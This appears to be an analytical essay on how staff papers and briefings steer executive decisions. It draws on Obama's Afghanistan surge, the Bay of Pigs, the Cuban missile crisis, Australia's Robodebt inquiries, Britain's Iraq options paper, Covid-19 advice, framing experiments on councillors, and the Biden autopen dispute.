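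Three of Obama's aides thought McChrystal's outline of a smaller plan sounded plausible. Petraeus called the plan "a recipe for a slow loss" and said the government would gradually lose ground. The outline and Petraeus's objection would have been useful to Obama two months earlier, but now he was about to decide, and McChrystal said he had not developed the plan in detail.

On November 25 Obama told Gates that the best he could do was 30,000 troops. This was the lowest figure in Gates's Option 2A, so Obama chose within the range the Pentagon had offered. It was also halfway between the hybrid option's 20,000 and McChrystal's rounded 40,000. The symmetry did not surprise Cartwright. Mullen had not wanted Obama to see the hybrid option, and without it 30,000 would have looked like the bottom of the serious range instead of the middle.

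The compromise was awkward to carry out. Obama had approved three brigades within the 30,000, and Howell said two would have fit easily, while three would have been tight but possible with 35,000 troops. When the Pentagon asked for another 4,500 support troops, Obama lost his temper and called the 30,000 a "hard cap". Gates later wrote that he came closer to resigning that day than at any other time in the job. Obama dictated six pages of terms for the military to prevent further reinterpretation. Small Wars Journal's *Woodward describes Obama's incoherent "terms sheet"* (2010) compared them to a legal contract. Obama announced the decision on December 1 and said the troops would begin to come home after 18 months.

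At the time, officials presented the Afghanistan decision as an ordinary choice from a list. Bergen reported that three of them said Obama had held ten meetings and picked the fastest deployment from a "menu" of troop options. Warden (2013), in *Was Obama's 2009 Afghanistan Surge Based on Sound Strategy?*, also credited Obama with considering several options but thought the strategy behind his choice was weak.

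Obama had more power over the Afghan decision than over the stimulus because he knew what the papers left out and had advisers willing to supply it. Romer had no ally like Biden to take her figure to Obama, and she mentioned it only briefly when she had the chance herself. But knowing about an alternative did not make it easy to choose. On the day he settled on 30,000 troops, Obama told his aides that it would be politically easier to send only 10,000 trainers and tell the public that this was the way out. Thomas Donilon, the deputy national security adviser, warned him that Gates might resign. Obama replied that this would be the difficult part, because no one on his national security team was stronger than Gates.

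## What happens when the briefing itself is wrong or incomplete?

Obama could complain about a missing option because Biden had helped to develop it. An executive who reads a false statement of fact usually gets no such warning, so she can choose sensibly from the options in front of her and still approve something that cannot work. An official may have left a fact out on purpose, people who knew it may have kept quiet because they expected it to be unwelcome, or nobody may have realized that the briefing was wrong. The briefing looks the same to her in each case. It often takes an inquiry with access to the files to establish which happened, and two inquiries into the same papers can disagree.

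### An escape route through a swamp

When John F. Kennedy took office in January 1961, the CIA was already training Cuban exiles to invade Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. Dwight Eisenhower had allowed the training, but Allen Dulles, the agency's director, and Richard Bissell, who ran its covert operations, still needed the new president's approval for the landing. According to *The Bureaucrat's Ten Commandments*, Kennedy feared that a complete failure would make him look very bad. Dulles and Bissell assured him that this was impossible because, if the exiles could not hold the beach, they would head for the nearby mountains and fight on as guerrillas.

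Fewer than a third of the men in the Bay of Pigs force had any guerrilla training, and an almost impenetrable swamp lay between the beach and the mountains. Nobody had told the exiles' leaders to retreat to the mountains if the landing failed. According to Gelb and Halperin, the CIA had promised them that American forces would intervene.

The assurance that the exiles could escape to the Escambray mountains had been more plausible under the CIA's first plan, which was to land them nearby, close to the town of Trinidad. In March Kennedy asked for something less conspicuous, and the planners moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, about 80 miles away, but kept the escape to the mountains in their briefings. The problem would have been easy to spot on a map, but Dulles and Bissell had shut out most of the experts and left no papers to check.

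Kennedy approved the landing on the condition that American forces would not fight. About 1,400 exiles went ashore on April 17, and within three days Castro's army had defeated them and begun rounding up nearly 1,200 prisoners.

Kennedy asked General Maxwell Taylor to find out what had gone wrong. Taylor's group reported that the president and his senior advisers had relied heavily on the guerrilla fallback when they approved the operation, but that the exiles had never really had that option. The group did not accuse anyone of deceiving Kennedy, but Dulles was one of its four members. The CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, was harsher in his own report that October. He concluded that the agency had become too absorbed in the operation to judge its chances realistically, and had failed to tell policymakers what the operation needed to succeed.

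Kirkpatrick described people who had partly fooled themselves, but notes that Dulles later wrote for an unpublished article suggest a more deliberate omission. In the notes, which the historian Lucien Vandenbroucke brought to light in 1984, Dulles wrote that he and his colleagues had avoided raising some of the plan's weaknesses. They expected Kennedy to authorize whatever the operation needed once the only alternative was to let it fail.

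The CIA gave Kennedy a false assurance about the Bay of Pigs invasion, and his other advisers did too little to correct it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Trinidad plan, an early version of the invasion, a "fair chance" of success. The general who drafted that phrase later explained that he had thought failure more than twice as likely as success, but a hopeful reader would not have understood the phrase that way. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, opposed the invasion in private memos but said little in the meetings, and he later reproached himself for his silence.

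### The "surgical" strike

Eighteen months later, after American spy planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, Kennedy wanted to know whether the Air Force could destroy the missiles and nothing else. Allison studied this crisis because a small group deciding under the threat of nuclear war should be the best case for treating a government as one rational actor. In the 1969 version of his paper, he argued that the group had ruled out a "surgical" strike because of a mistake about the missiles.

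Most of Kennedy's advisers at first favored an air strike, and they left the details to the Air Force. Its planners started from an existing plan for a much larger attack on Cuba. They proposed to bomb the missile sites, storage depots, airfields and the artillery facing the American naval base at Guantánamo. American manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", so the planners assumed the Soviets might move some before the bombers arrived, and they called for heavy bombing over a wide area. The number of sorties in the plan bewildered Kennedy's advisers.

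By October 20 Kennedy had tentatively chosen a naval blockade. The next morning he asked General Walter Sweeney, the head of Tactical Air Command, about a limited strike once more. He learned that the bombers could destroy at most 90 percent of the known missiles, and he kept to the blockade. In the second week of the crisis, officials looked more closely and found that the missiles were hard to move, since taking one down and setting it up elsewhere took about six days. The planners then worked out a narrower strike, which went back on the list of options.

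Graham Allison called the advice Kennedy received false, but Robert McNamara's notes of the October 21 meeting, which the State Department later published, make it look more reasonable. General Walter Sweeney recommended an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba and expected it to succeed, but Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave the estimate that it would destroy 90 percent of the known missiles. McNamara noted that these were probably no more than 60 percent of the missiles on the island. On those figures, even a perfectly executed strike could have left nearly half the missiles in place (0.9 × 0.6 = 54 percent destroyed). Better information about how fast the Soviets could move the missiles would not have changed that estimate.

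Nobody seems to have misled Kennedy on purpose. Sweeney and Taylor both favored bombing, yet their estimate helped defeat the proposal. If the "mobile" label was an error, it was the kind Allison's organizational model predicts, in which officials answer a new question with an existing plan and manual. Such an error may also have been lucky, because a strike was more dangerous than Kennedy's advisers knew when they compared it with a blockade. Soviet officials later disclosed that they had about 40,000 troops in Cuba, several times the American estimate, along with short-range nuclear weapons. Without this information, the advisers would have underestimated the danger of a strike whatever the Air Force told them.

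### Robodebt: the warning

In 2015 Australia began a scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, developed the scheme, and the minister for social services put it forward as a budget measure. A separate department, the Department of Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy and law.

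Under the law, officials had to count a person's earnings in the fortnight she earned them, but the tax office had only annual figures. Human Services proposed to spread those figures evenly over the period of employment and compare the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a casual worker earns $13,000 in the first half of the year, then has no work for 13 fortnights, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. If her employer's records show her as employed for the whole year, averaging assigns her an income of $500 in each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden $500 in each fortnight she claimed benefits. She could correct the figures online, but if she did not respond, the department would treat the average as her income and bill her.

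Lawyers at Social Services advised in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* notes that the Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time. But Social Services officials objected repeatedly in January and February 2015.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) traces those objections almost hour by hour. On January 20, Social Services told Human Services in writing that neither current policy nor legislation supported the proposal. Jason Ryman, one of the Human Services officials developing it, drafted a reply arguing that no law specified how to calculate a debt. He asked two colleagues to check it: "Hand on heart time – any exposure?" One wrote back that she didn't think so. Human Services had also consulted its own lawyers that month, but they answered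 only the three specific questions Ryman had asked them, none of which was about whether averaging was lawful.

| Date in 2015 | Paper | What it contained on averaging and the law |
|---|---|---|
| January 15 | Brief for Marise Payne, minister for human services | "Income smoothing" would need a change of policy and perhaps of legislation |
| February 12 | Minute to Scott Morrison, minister for social services | Social Services had advised that the measure needed legislation |
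| February 27, before a meeting | Draft cabinet proposal | Tax office income spread equally over the period of employment |
| February 27, after the meeting | Redraft | No change to how officials assessed income, and no legislation required |
| March 25 | Proposal before the cabinet's budget committee | The same assurance, and no mention of averaging |

Morrison therefore saw the warning in February. On February 20 he signed the minute, agreeing that Human Services should develop the measure and keep working with Social Services on policy and legislative changes.

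### Robodebt: the redraft

A few days later Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary at Human Services, told her counterpart at Social Services, Serena Wilson, that Morrison wanted to go ahead without legislation. Wilson consulted her staff and told Golightly that the department's "bottom line" was that officials could not change how they calculated income without legislation.

On the morning of February 27, Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager in charge of the proposal, met two Social Services officials, Murray Kimber and Paul McBride, and told them that a revised version would not use averaging to calculate debts. He then had Ryman replace the sentence that described averaging with a statement that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed". Ryman also wrote in the checklist at the end that no legislation was needed, and had the new draft ready by 1:37 p.m. The redraft appeared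 to satisfy both Golightly and Wilson, though the scheme was the same.

Social Services officials kept trying to get the warning back into the paper. Their lawyers advised on March 4 that the package would need at least some legislation. An official asked budget staff to tell Ryman that the checklist should mention this, but he apparently never got the message. A Human Services budget officer did not pass on another warning, sent on March 3, until March 6. Kimber did reach Ryman's superior, Scott Britton, writing to him on March 5 that the proposal needed to indicate that legislation would be required. Britton acknowledged the email, but nobody changed the paper.

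On March 6 government solicitors advised that no legislation was needed to authorize the proposal's spending. Whether the department could lawfully calculate debts by averaging was a different question. The two officials may have misread the advice, although Ryman later said he had understood the difference. Later correspondence between the two departments contained no further warning about the main part of the scheme.

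The cabinet's budget committee approved the measure on March 25. It was one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio alone. The committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks. Its members worked from Department of Finance summaries and usually paid little attention to the attached proposals, so they might not have read the warning even if it had been restored to the checklist.

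Human Services ran the scheme until late 2019, shortly after the solicitor-general advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government then canceled the debts and repaid the money. A Federal Court judge said the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

### Robodebt: two inquiries, two verdicts

Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, reported in July 2023. In a chapter that she sealed, she found that Withnell had deliberately set out to mislead the cabinet committee, and that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, had been knowingly involved in misleading it. She also found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled. He knew in February that the measure needed legislation, and in her view he should have asked why the paper he presented in March indicated the opposite.

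Holmes referred Withnell, Wilson, Campbell, Morrison and two others to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The commission first declined to act, but reconsidered after its inspector criticized how it had handled a conflict of interest. Kylie Kilgour, a deputy commissioner, questioned all six and 33 other witnesses in private and reached narrower conclusions in 2026.

Kilgour found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services and that this was serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had told Holmes that the department had abandoned averaging, but he told Kilgour that officials would still have used it as a last resort, after investigating a case by hand. Kilgour rejected both accounts. Human Services could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand, while the proposal provided for about 867,000 over three years. Its estimated savings of A$1.2 billion depended on averaging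 the income of everyone who did not reply.

She was not satisfied that Withnell had meant to mislead the cabinet. Ryman and Britton sincerely believed that the law already allowed averaging as a last resort, because compliance officers had long used it when they could find no better evidence. Kilgour thought they might have persuaded Withnell by late February. If so, he lied to Social Services to get past an objection he thought mistaken, and the false checklist entry was an error. This reading is generous, because he had also removed the description of averaging that would have let other readers judge the legal point.

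Kilgour found that neither Campbell nor Morrison had engaged in corrupt conduct. Kilgour accepted Morrison's testimony that he saw no inconsistency between the two papers, because the February minute only authorized further work and the March proposal was the departments' final advice. The two inquiries disagreed about what Morrison would have heard if he had asked, but either answer would have been wrong and would probably have reassured him. Holmes thought Wilson would have told him that Human Services had dropped averaging. Kilgour thought that Kimber and McBride had by then accepted averaging as lawful, and that Morrison would have heard that Social Services now understood the scheme better.

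Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed Kilgour's report as clearing him of the allegation that he had misled the cabinet. The report did clear him of dishonesty, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission also confirmed that the paper he presented was misleading. Kilgour blamed both departments for failing to tell Morrison and other ministers that the scheme needed legislation.

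Self-censorship also played a part. Witnesses described Golightly as a frightening manager to whom few subordinates would bring bad news, and Kilgour thought Withnell had probably deceived Social Services because he was worn out by her demands. Golightly died before either inquiry could question her. It is also unclear why she thought Morrison wanted to avoid legislation. He denied saying so, and the officials who testified to Kilgour said he had not told them that. Kilgour suspected that senior officials had assumed it because the government had trouble getting bills through the Senate. However, Morrison had publicly encouraged a tough approach. Holmes's introduction, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), records that in January 2015 Morrison described himself as planning to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

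The omission persisted after the cabinet's decision. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme and concluded that it complied with the law. Kilgour found that Wilson had intentionally misled that investigation, and that this was also serious corrupt conduct. She did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution, because their most important admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

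Holmes recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs legislation to be lawful, as the Goulburn Post reported. The 2015 form already had a line for legislation, and the officials who wanted the measure approved had filled it in. Kilgour thought attaching a written opinion from an independent lawyer to the proposal would be the most effective protection.

### The Iraq paper the cabinet did not discuss

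In the Robodebt case, officials removed a warning from a paper before it went to ministers. In Britain in 2002, officials put the warnings in a paper, but most ministers did not receive it.

The Cabinet Office's Iraq options paper went to Tony Blair on March 8, 2002, a year before the invasion. Officials described two broad courses of action, tightening the existing policy of containment or removing Saddam Hussein by force, but made no recommendation. They called containment partially successful and the least bad option. They wrote that Iraq was continuing to develop weapons of mass destruction, "although our intelligence is poor" (Cabinet Office, 2002). They also wrote that an invasion would need a legal justification and that, subject to the advice of the government's law officers, none currently existed.

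This paper was fairly candid by the standards of the options memos in earlier cases, but it wasn't meant for making a decision. John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry found that relatively junior officials had prepared it as background and that senior officials had never formally considered or approved it. The Ministry of Defence had not agreed to the text. Blair's foreign policy adviser sent it to him in a bundle of reading for a meeting with George W. Bush in April.

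The cabinet had discussed Iraq the day before, on March 7. The Iraq Inquiry found that neither Blair nor his colleagues had by then received any considered advice on the options from across the government. Clare Short, the international development secretary, later complained that most of the cabinet never saw the paper.

Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed the intelligence on Iraq's weapons in 2004. He counted 24 cabinet meetings with Iraq as a specific item in the year before the war. He found that officials had written excellent papers, but the cabinet and its committees did not discuss them. Ministers relied instead on oral briefings from Blair, the foreign secretary and the defense secretary. Other ministers could ask questions, but Butler thought it was much harder for them to contribute without having read anything in advance.

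Butler found a similar loss of detail in the government's public dossier of September 2002. Intelligence officials had told ministers that spring that their information on Iraq's weapons was patchy. The dossier left out most of these warnings, and Butler concluded that it relied on the intelligence more heavily than its quality justified, though he found no evidence that anyone had deliberately distorted it. Chilcot, reporting in 2016, concluded that the government had presented its judgments about the threat with unjustified certainty.

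The legal advice also reached the cabinet in shortened form. On March 7, 2003, Attorney General Peter Goldsmith sent Blair a long opinion. He thought there was a reasonable case for war without another United Nations resolution, but that getting one would be the safest legal course. Ten days later the cabinet had only his short written answer to Parliament, in which he said the war was lawful and gave none of the opposing arguments. Goldsmith had become more certain by then, so the answer did not misstate his conclusion. Chilcot thought ministers should have seen written advice that set out the risks. He also noted that they had shown little interest in questioning Goldsmith, who was at the meeting.

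Neither inquiry found that officials had used the options paper to deceive the cabinet. Blair had the paper and chose not to have the cabinet discuss it, and his colleagues did not insist. He mostly controlled the agenda, and other ministers who shared formal responsibility for the decision were kept short of information.

### Covid-19 and the cost of waiting

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry examined a case in which ministers received constant expert advice under great pressure. In early 2020, they relied on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel of scientists the government convenes in a crisis. Boris Johnson announced the first national lockdown on March 23.

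Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the response of all four UK governments was often "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). All four had failed to appreciate the scale of the threat. *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025) reported her finding that earlier action could have prevented more than 20,000 deaths.

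These findings are about how well governments understood the danger and how quickly they acted. Hallett found that ministers' options had narrowed, but she did not find that the form of the advice was the cause. She thought the lockdowns saved lives, but that they became inevitable only because of what governments had done and failed to do beforehand. Ministers might have contained the virus with milder measures in February, but because they waited, they had far less choice by late March.

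The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2, 2A, 2B, 2C Report* (2025) recommends broader participation in SAGE, including open recruitment of experts. That makes most sense if the group had drawn on too narrow a range of views. Two House of Commons committees had gone further in 2021, criticizing ministers and scientists for assuming in the first weeks that they could only manage the spread of the virus, when several Asian governments were trying to stop it. The committees saw "groupthink" in this agreement between ministers and their scientific advisers. On that account, Johnson's advisers had failed to take the alternative seriously enough themselves, rather than hiding it from him.

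## Do staff papers change decisions, or record what the executive already wanted?

Historians and official inquiries examined most of the papers described so far because something had gone wrong. Such cases can show that a drafter can steer an executive, but not how often this happens, and they rarely show whether a different paper would have changed the decision. Staff who want to keep their jobs learn what the executive will sign, so when a president accepts every recommendation, they may be recommending only what he already wanted.

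### Experiments on officials and politicians

In *How bureaucrats shape political decisions* (2021), Blom-Hansen, Baekgaard and Serritzlew, political scientists at Aarhus University in Denmark, argue that officials can steer politicians through information only if three conditions hold. Officials must be willing to use information for this purpose, politicians must rely on it, and the way officials present it must affect what politicians prefer. The researchers found evidence for each condition in data from officials and politicians in five political systems.

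Officials might not admit to steering if asked directly, so Blom-Hansen and colleagues used a list experiment. They randomly divided officials into two groups, then showed one group a list of uncontroversial statements and the other the same list plus a controversial one. Each official reported only how many statements he or she agreed with, so the researchers could not tell who agreed with the controversial one. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of officials who agreed with it.

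Suppose officials with the short list agree with 2.1 statements on average, and officials with the long list agree with 2.6. Because the lists were assigned at random, the extra 0.5 probably comes from the added statement, which means about half the officials agree with it. The method assumes that the added statement doesn't change how people answer the others. The estimate is also imprecise. If each group has 200 officials, and their counts typically differ from the average by about one statement, the true share could easily be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent.

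The researchers concluded that officials were generally willing to influence decisions through the information they provided. But an official who is willing to slant a paper may never do it, because other offices would notice during clearance or because the minister already wants the same thing.

Blom-Hansen and colleagues studied whether politicians rely on officials by using a decision board, an online display from which politicians select information from different sources. The board records what politicians consult without asking them, which is useful because few want to look dependent on their staff. The politicians did turn to officials' information. The researchers acknowledged that the board was somewhat artificial. It may understate how much an executive depends on officials, because a minister reading a submission usually has no other sources laid out beside it.

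The remaining condition is that presentation matters. Christensen (2018), in *Let’s look at the facts*, describes framing experiments that he and the same three colleagues ran on 1,025 city councilors in Denmark, 2,257 in Flanders, 1,756 in Italy and 884 in the United States. Each councilor rated short proposals on a five-point scale. The researchers kept the proposals the same but randomly varied how they presented them.

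| What varied | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A neighboring town's citizens were "60 percent satisfied" or "40 percent dissatisfied" with a similar change | Fewer staffed hours at libraries (in the US, fewer walk-in hours at the police station) | More support after "satisfied" in all four countries |
| An appealing title, or a reminder that other services would get lower priority | Better care for the elderly (in the US, better parks) | A gap of about 0.5 to 0.8 points |
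| A left-wing or right-wing think tank supported the idea | Outsourcing technical services | No consistent effect |

A gap of half a point or more could swing a close vote but would not turn a firm opponent into a supporter. The researchers arguably changed more than the presentation, because "60 percent satisfied" and "40 percent dissatisfied" are equivalent only if nobody was neutral, and the reminder about other services, though obvious, was relevant. Still, drafters influence decisions in the same way when they choose which true statements to include.

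Because these experiments assigned the wording at random, they also rule out the possibility that officials tailored it to councilors' existing views. In a real council, an official might write "satisfied" for a councilor who already liked the plan and "dissatisfied" for one who didn't. The wording would then match the decision without having caused it.

In *Shaping Political Preferences* (2016), the Aarhus researchers Blom-Hansen, Baekgaard and Serritzlew gave 1,205 Danish local politicians different amounts of information about costs. They found that this information could affect politicians' preferences more than their party or committee did. They kept the sender the same throughout because politicians might otherwise have deferred to a powerful official instead of responding to the figures.

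City councilors are much easier to recruit than ministers, and few of them do the job full-time. Christensen got answers from about 40 percent of Denmark's 2,445 councilors, whereas the Danish parliament has only 179 members. The closest evidence on national politicians comes from Lior Sheffer and colleagues, who gave decision problems to members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, in samples of 18 to 113. They were at least as prone as ordinary citizens to several well-known errors. They were more inclined than citizens to persist with a failing project because they had already spent money on it, and to stick with whichever policy the problem described as the status quo. A drafter could exploit the second tendency by presenting his favored option as a continuation of current policy.

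### Evidence the reader does not want

Politicians are much harder to move when the evidence conflicts with their politics. Christensen and his colleagues showed Danish councilors the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied parents at two schools and asked which school had done better. It took some arithmetic to see that 84 percent of parents were satisfied at one school and 75 percent at the other. When the schools were labeled A and B, about three-quarters of the councilors answered correctly, whatever their politics.

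When the table labeled one school public and the other private, the councilors' views on privatization interfered with how they read the figures. The researchers also tested a less political subject, road maintenance. Across the two subjects, councilors whose views fit the figures were right 84 to 98 percent of the time, compared with only 38 to 61 percent for those whose views clashed with the figures most.

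Giving councilors more evidence did not make them less biased. In an experiment on rehabilitation centers, they saw a table covering one, three or five kinds of treatment, with the same center ahead in all of them. When the private center was ahead, the difference in accuracy between the strongest supporters and opponents of private services grew from 28 percentage points with one treatment to 50 with five. Christensen suggests that the longer tables may have overwhelmed councilors, who then relied on their political views. Asking councilors to justify their answers in writing also made them more biased, but tended to make ordinary Danes less biased.

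Councilors also changed their criteria. When the schools were anonymous, those who favored the public sector tended to care more about students' well-being than about test scores. When they learned that the public school had better scores and the private school had happier students, most decided that scores mattered more. Even if a drafter includes a scoring table, an executive can still reweight the criteria after seeing which option wins.

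A drafter seems to have more influence over a reader who has no strong view on a subject, such as library hours, than over one who has already decided. Officials presumably notice this, and if they expect a minister to misread unwelcome evidence, they have little reason to send it. Over time, the papers she receives will increasingly match her views.

### Advice by department

Councilors in the experiments read a single page alone, but presidents hear from several departments. *Informing the Leader*, Robert Schub's study of Cold War texts, showed that what a president hears depends partly on the adviser's department. State Department officials were much more likely than others to discuss an adversary's politics.

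Different departments told the president different things about the same crisis, which counts against the view that staff only wrote what he wanted to read. But Schub explains the differences by a division of labor, in which leaders who are short of time delegate collecting information to the heads of specialized departments. The president may therefore have been getting the variety he had asked for.

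Schub and three other political scientists, including Jost and Kertzer, then looked for effects on the decisions themselves. They estimated how hawkish 1,134 American decision-makers were and examined 2,685 discussions between presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers allowed for the president's own leanings. This is some of the best evidence that advisers influence presidents' decisions. However, a president already inclined to use force in a particular crisis may invite more hawks to the meeting. *The Role of Advisors* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) notes that leaders design the decision-making process partly to regulate advisers' influence.

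### The president chooses the advisers

The strongest case that staff papers don't steer decisions starts from the president's control over the staff. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, argued that the people a president puts in charge of departments mostly share his values, feel some personal loyalty to him and lose their jobs if they disagree too much. The president also decides who gets to speak to him, and can change a department's budget, responsibilities and morale. If an adviser's views partly come from the president, a memo that persuades the president is weak evidence that the adviser has independent power.

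Krasner also doubted that officials simply speak for their departments. In the Cuban missile crisis, the secretary of defense was much less warlike than the military. Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state, had no department to defend, and Robert Kennedy and Theodore Sorensen were loyal to the president. In discussions of Vietnam in 1966 and 1967, the secretary of defense argued for diplomacy while the secretary of state defended the military's prerogatives.

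Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from Kennedy's decision to blockade Cuba rather than bomb the Soviet missiles there. Blom-Hansen and colleagues begin their 2021 article with an example of officials' information changing a president's choice: the Air Force's advice that it could not carry out a "surgical" strike on the missiles. Krasner thought the advice might have made little difference, because a surprise attack would have invited comparisons with Pearl Harbor and a blockade left Kennedy free to bomb later. After the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy might also have discounted a more optimistic estimate from the military.

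In Krasner's view, Kennedy had already made the most important choice when he ruled out doing nothing or relying on diplomacy. Both options were on his advisers' list, and he dropped them because they did not interest him. Later in the crisis, after an American spy plane was lost over Cuba, he vetoed his advisers' decision to bomb an anti-aircraft missile base.

In a 1992 article, Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond checked whether the conclusions of Allison's three models followed from their assumptions, and decided that all three models needed substantial reformulation. They thought Allison paid too little attention to hierarchy in describing bargaining among officials, since a president can give orders to the people he is supposedly bargaining with. They also argued that simple routines can add up to sophisticated behavior, so options built from standard plans are not necessarily crude.

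Officials often adapt to the executive without being told to. Bach observes that they develop policy ideas in a political context and have to anticipate how the politicians who make the decision will react. Drafters may therefore never write down options they expect the minister to reject.

Krasner conceded that some options never reach the president and that presidents sometimes don't look beyond the ones they receive. He thought this happened only when the president was not paying attention, and that a president's values determine what he pays attention to. This is a good argument about responsibility, because voters can reasonably blame a president for failing to ask for other options. But it does not show that the paper had no effect, since a drafter can steer an executive who is not paying attention.

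The same may be true of politically weak executives. In Danish municipalities where the mayor's party has an absolute majority, the administration plays a markedly smaller part in setting the agenda. Krasner also conceded that a president in a crisis may have to accept options he could have changed with more time.

### Truman and Israel

Harry Truman clearly overruled his staff when he recognized Israel in 1948, but one of their papers had caused him trouble two months earlier. The United Nations had voted, with American support, to partition Palestine into a Jewish state and an Arab one. State Department officials came to believe that partition would not work and drafted a speech proposing a temporary UN trusteeship instead. Truman approved the draft for use if necessary.

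On March 18 Truman privately assured the Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann that he still supported partition. The next day the American ambassador to the United Nations gave the speech. Truman wrote on his calendar, "The first I know about it is what I see in the papers!" He had approved the text but did not think he had approved a change of policy. Officials may not have made clear to him what the speech would mean, or he may not have read it closely enough.

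In May Truman arranged to hear the other side by asking Clark Clifford to prepare the case for recognizing the new Jewish state. Clifford argued it in front of George Marshall on May 12. Marshall said he would vote against Truman in November if the president followed Clifford's advice. Truman recognized Israel on May 14, eleven minutes after it came into existence.

The State Department had clearly not been writing what Truman wanted to read, and its open opposition did not stop him. His decision therefore counts against both accounts in their simple form. But the department was unusually easy to resist in this case, because Truman cared about the subject, had an adviser outside the department to argue for the alternative, and knew exactly what he was rejecting. He could not have overruled the March speech in the same way, because he did not realize beforehand that he disagreed with it.

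### Why agreement proves so little

A minister who signs 95 of every 100 recommendations may be approving whatever her officials want, or they may know her well enough to recommend what she wants. Her record would look the same in both cases. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the minister signs every proposal she gets, including the one that costs twice as much as she would like. Her refusals aren't much more informative. Officials who expect her to say no may not send the paper, so she could refuse few papers either because they control her or because they are afraid of her.

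Measuring a drafter's influence requires knowing what the same minister would have done with a different paper. If she had an 80 percent chance of approving a program after reading one version and a 50 percent chance after reading another, the choice of version would change the chance of approval by 30 percentage points. But she reads only one version, so researchers have to look for other evidence that would differ depending on whether the paper changed her decision or recorded what she already wanted.

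| Evidence | If the drafter steered | If the drafter anticipated | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| An option deleted from a draft | The executive might have wanted it | The executive had already shown that he did not | Drafters seldom record their reasons |
| Dissent among the staff | Someone objects that the paper hides a choice or a fact | Staff argue about what the executive will accept | People who lost the argument tell the story later |
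| A new executive, same officials | The advice stays much the same | The advice changes to suit the new reader | Events may also have changed |
| Random variation in the paper | Decisions change with the paper | Decisions stay the same | Hard to arrange for real decisions |

A deleted draft proves that someone narrowed the options, but not why. Lawrence Summers cut the $1.2 trillion stimulus option because he was anticipating Congress's reaction, not Obama's. The Working Group's November 1964 drafts on Vietnam also don't settle why the options were narrowed.

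An executive's reaction to a missing option can help show whether a paper only recorded what he already wanted. Obama complained about McChrystal's options and kept looking for another, so the officers had evidently not just written down what he wanted. Johnson heard a negotiated settlement listed and then dropped in the same meeting and, according to the surviving record, did not ask about it.

Dates can also help show whether a paper changed a decision. If an executive stated a preference before anyone began the paper, the drafter may only have been supplying reasons for it. Larry Berman made this kind of argument about Johnson's July 1965 decision to send more troops to Vietnam. Dissents are most useful when officials wrote them at the time. The emails that Social Services officials sent about Robodebt are much better evidence than their memories would be years later.

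Britain provides a natural test because most officials stay when the government changes. If a department recommends the same road to ministers from opposing parties, the ministers' wishes can't easily explain the recommendation. If it first raises the road's drawbacks in the week after an election, the more likely explanation is that officials are anticipating what the new ministers want. The test works less well in Washington, where a new president replaces many of the senior advisers. Comparing papers from before and after a change of staff under the same president is more useful there.

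Researchers can fully separate a paper's effect from what its reader already wanted only by randomly varying the papers that officials receive. So far, they have mostly done this with invented proposals and local politicians. As a result, the evidence on cause and effect is clearest for the least important decisions and weakest for those made by or near a president.

A staff paper can also record what the executive wanted and still change the decision. The executive may set the aim but have no say in how the drafter describes the ways to reach it. Staff may also guess wrongly what the executive wants, as Human Services officials may have done with Scott Morrison. A minister may sign such a paper even though it doesn't reflect her wishes, because she assumes her officials had good reasons for it.

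### What a ticked box proves

A dispute over decision memos and the autopen in Joe Biden's presidency shows that a record of approval does not settle the question either. An autopen is a machine that reproduces a person's signature. The Justice Department advised in 2005 that a president could direct a subordinate to use one to put his signature on a bill, as long as the president himself had decided to sign it.

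In October 2025 the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee reported that Biden's aides had concealed his decline and had used the autopen without adequate proof that the decisions were his. It said it considered any executive action signed by autopen void unless written approval from the time could be traced to Biden himself.

Neera Tanden, Biden's staff secretary from 2021 to 2023, told the committee that she sent decision memos to members of Biden's inner circle to get approval for autopen signatures, and that she did not know what happened to the memos before they came back approved. The record therefore lacked an account of the step at which the president was supposed to choose. But the majority's report contained no direct evidence that aides had enacted a policy without Biden's knowledge.

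Biden had already replied in June 2025 that he made the decisions himself, and called any suggestion otherwise "ridiculous and false". In July he told The New York Times that he had approved the pardons and commutations orally, and that his staff used the autopen because there were so many documents. When the majority published its report, his spokesperson said the investigation had confirmed that Biden made the decisions and that there had been no conspiracy or cover-up.

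The two sides were arguing about whether Biden had exercised his formal authority. If Biden had personally ticked a box on every memo, the ticks would have shown that he agreed to the words beside them, but not that he had read the annexes, that the facts were right or that nobody had removed an option. A missing tick doesn't show that a president made no decision, because presidents also decide aloud.

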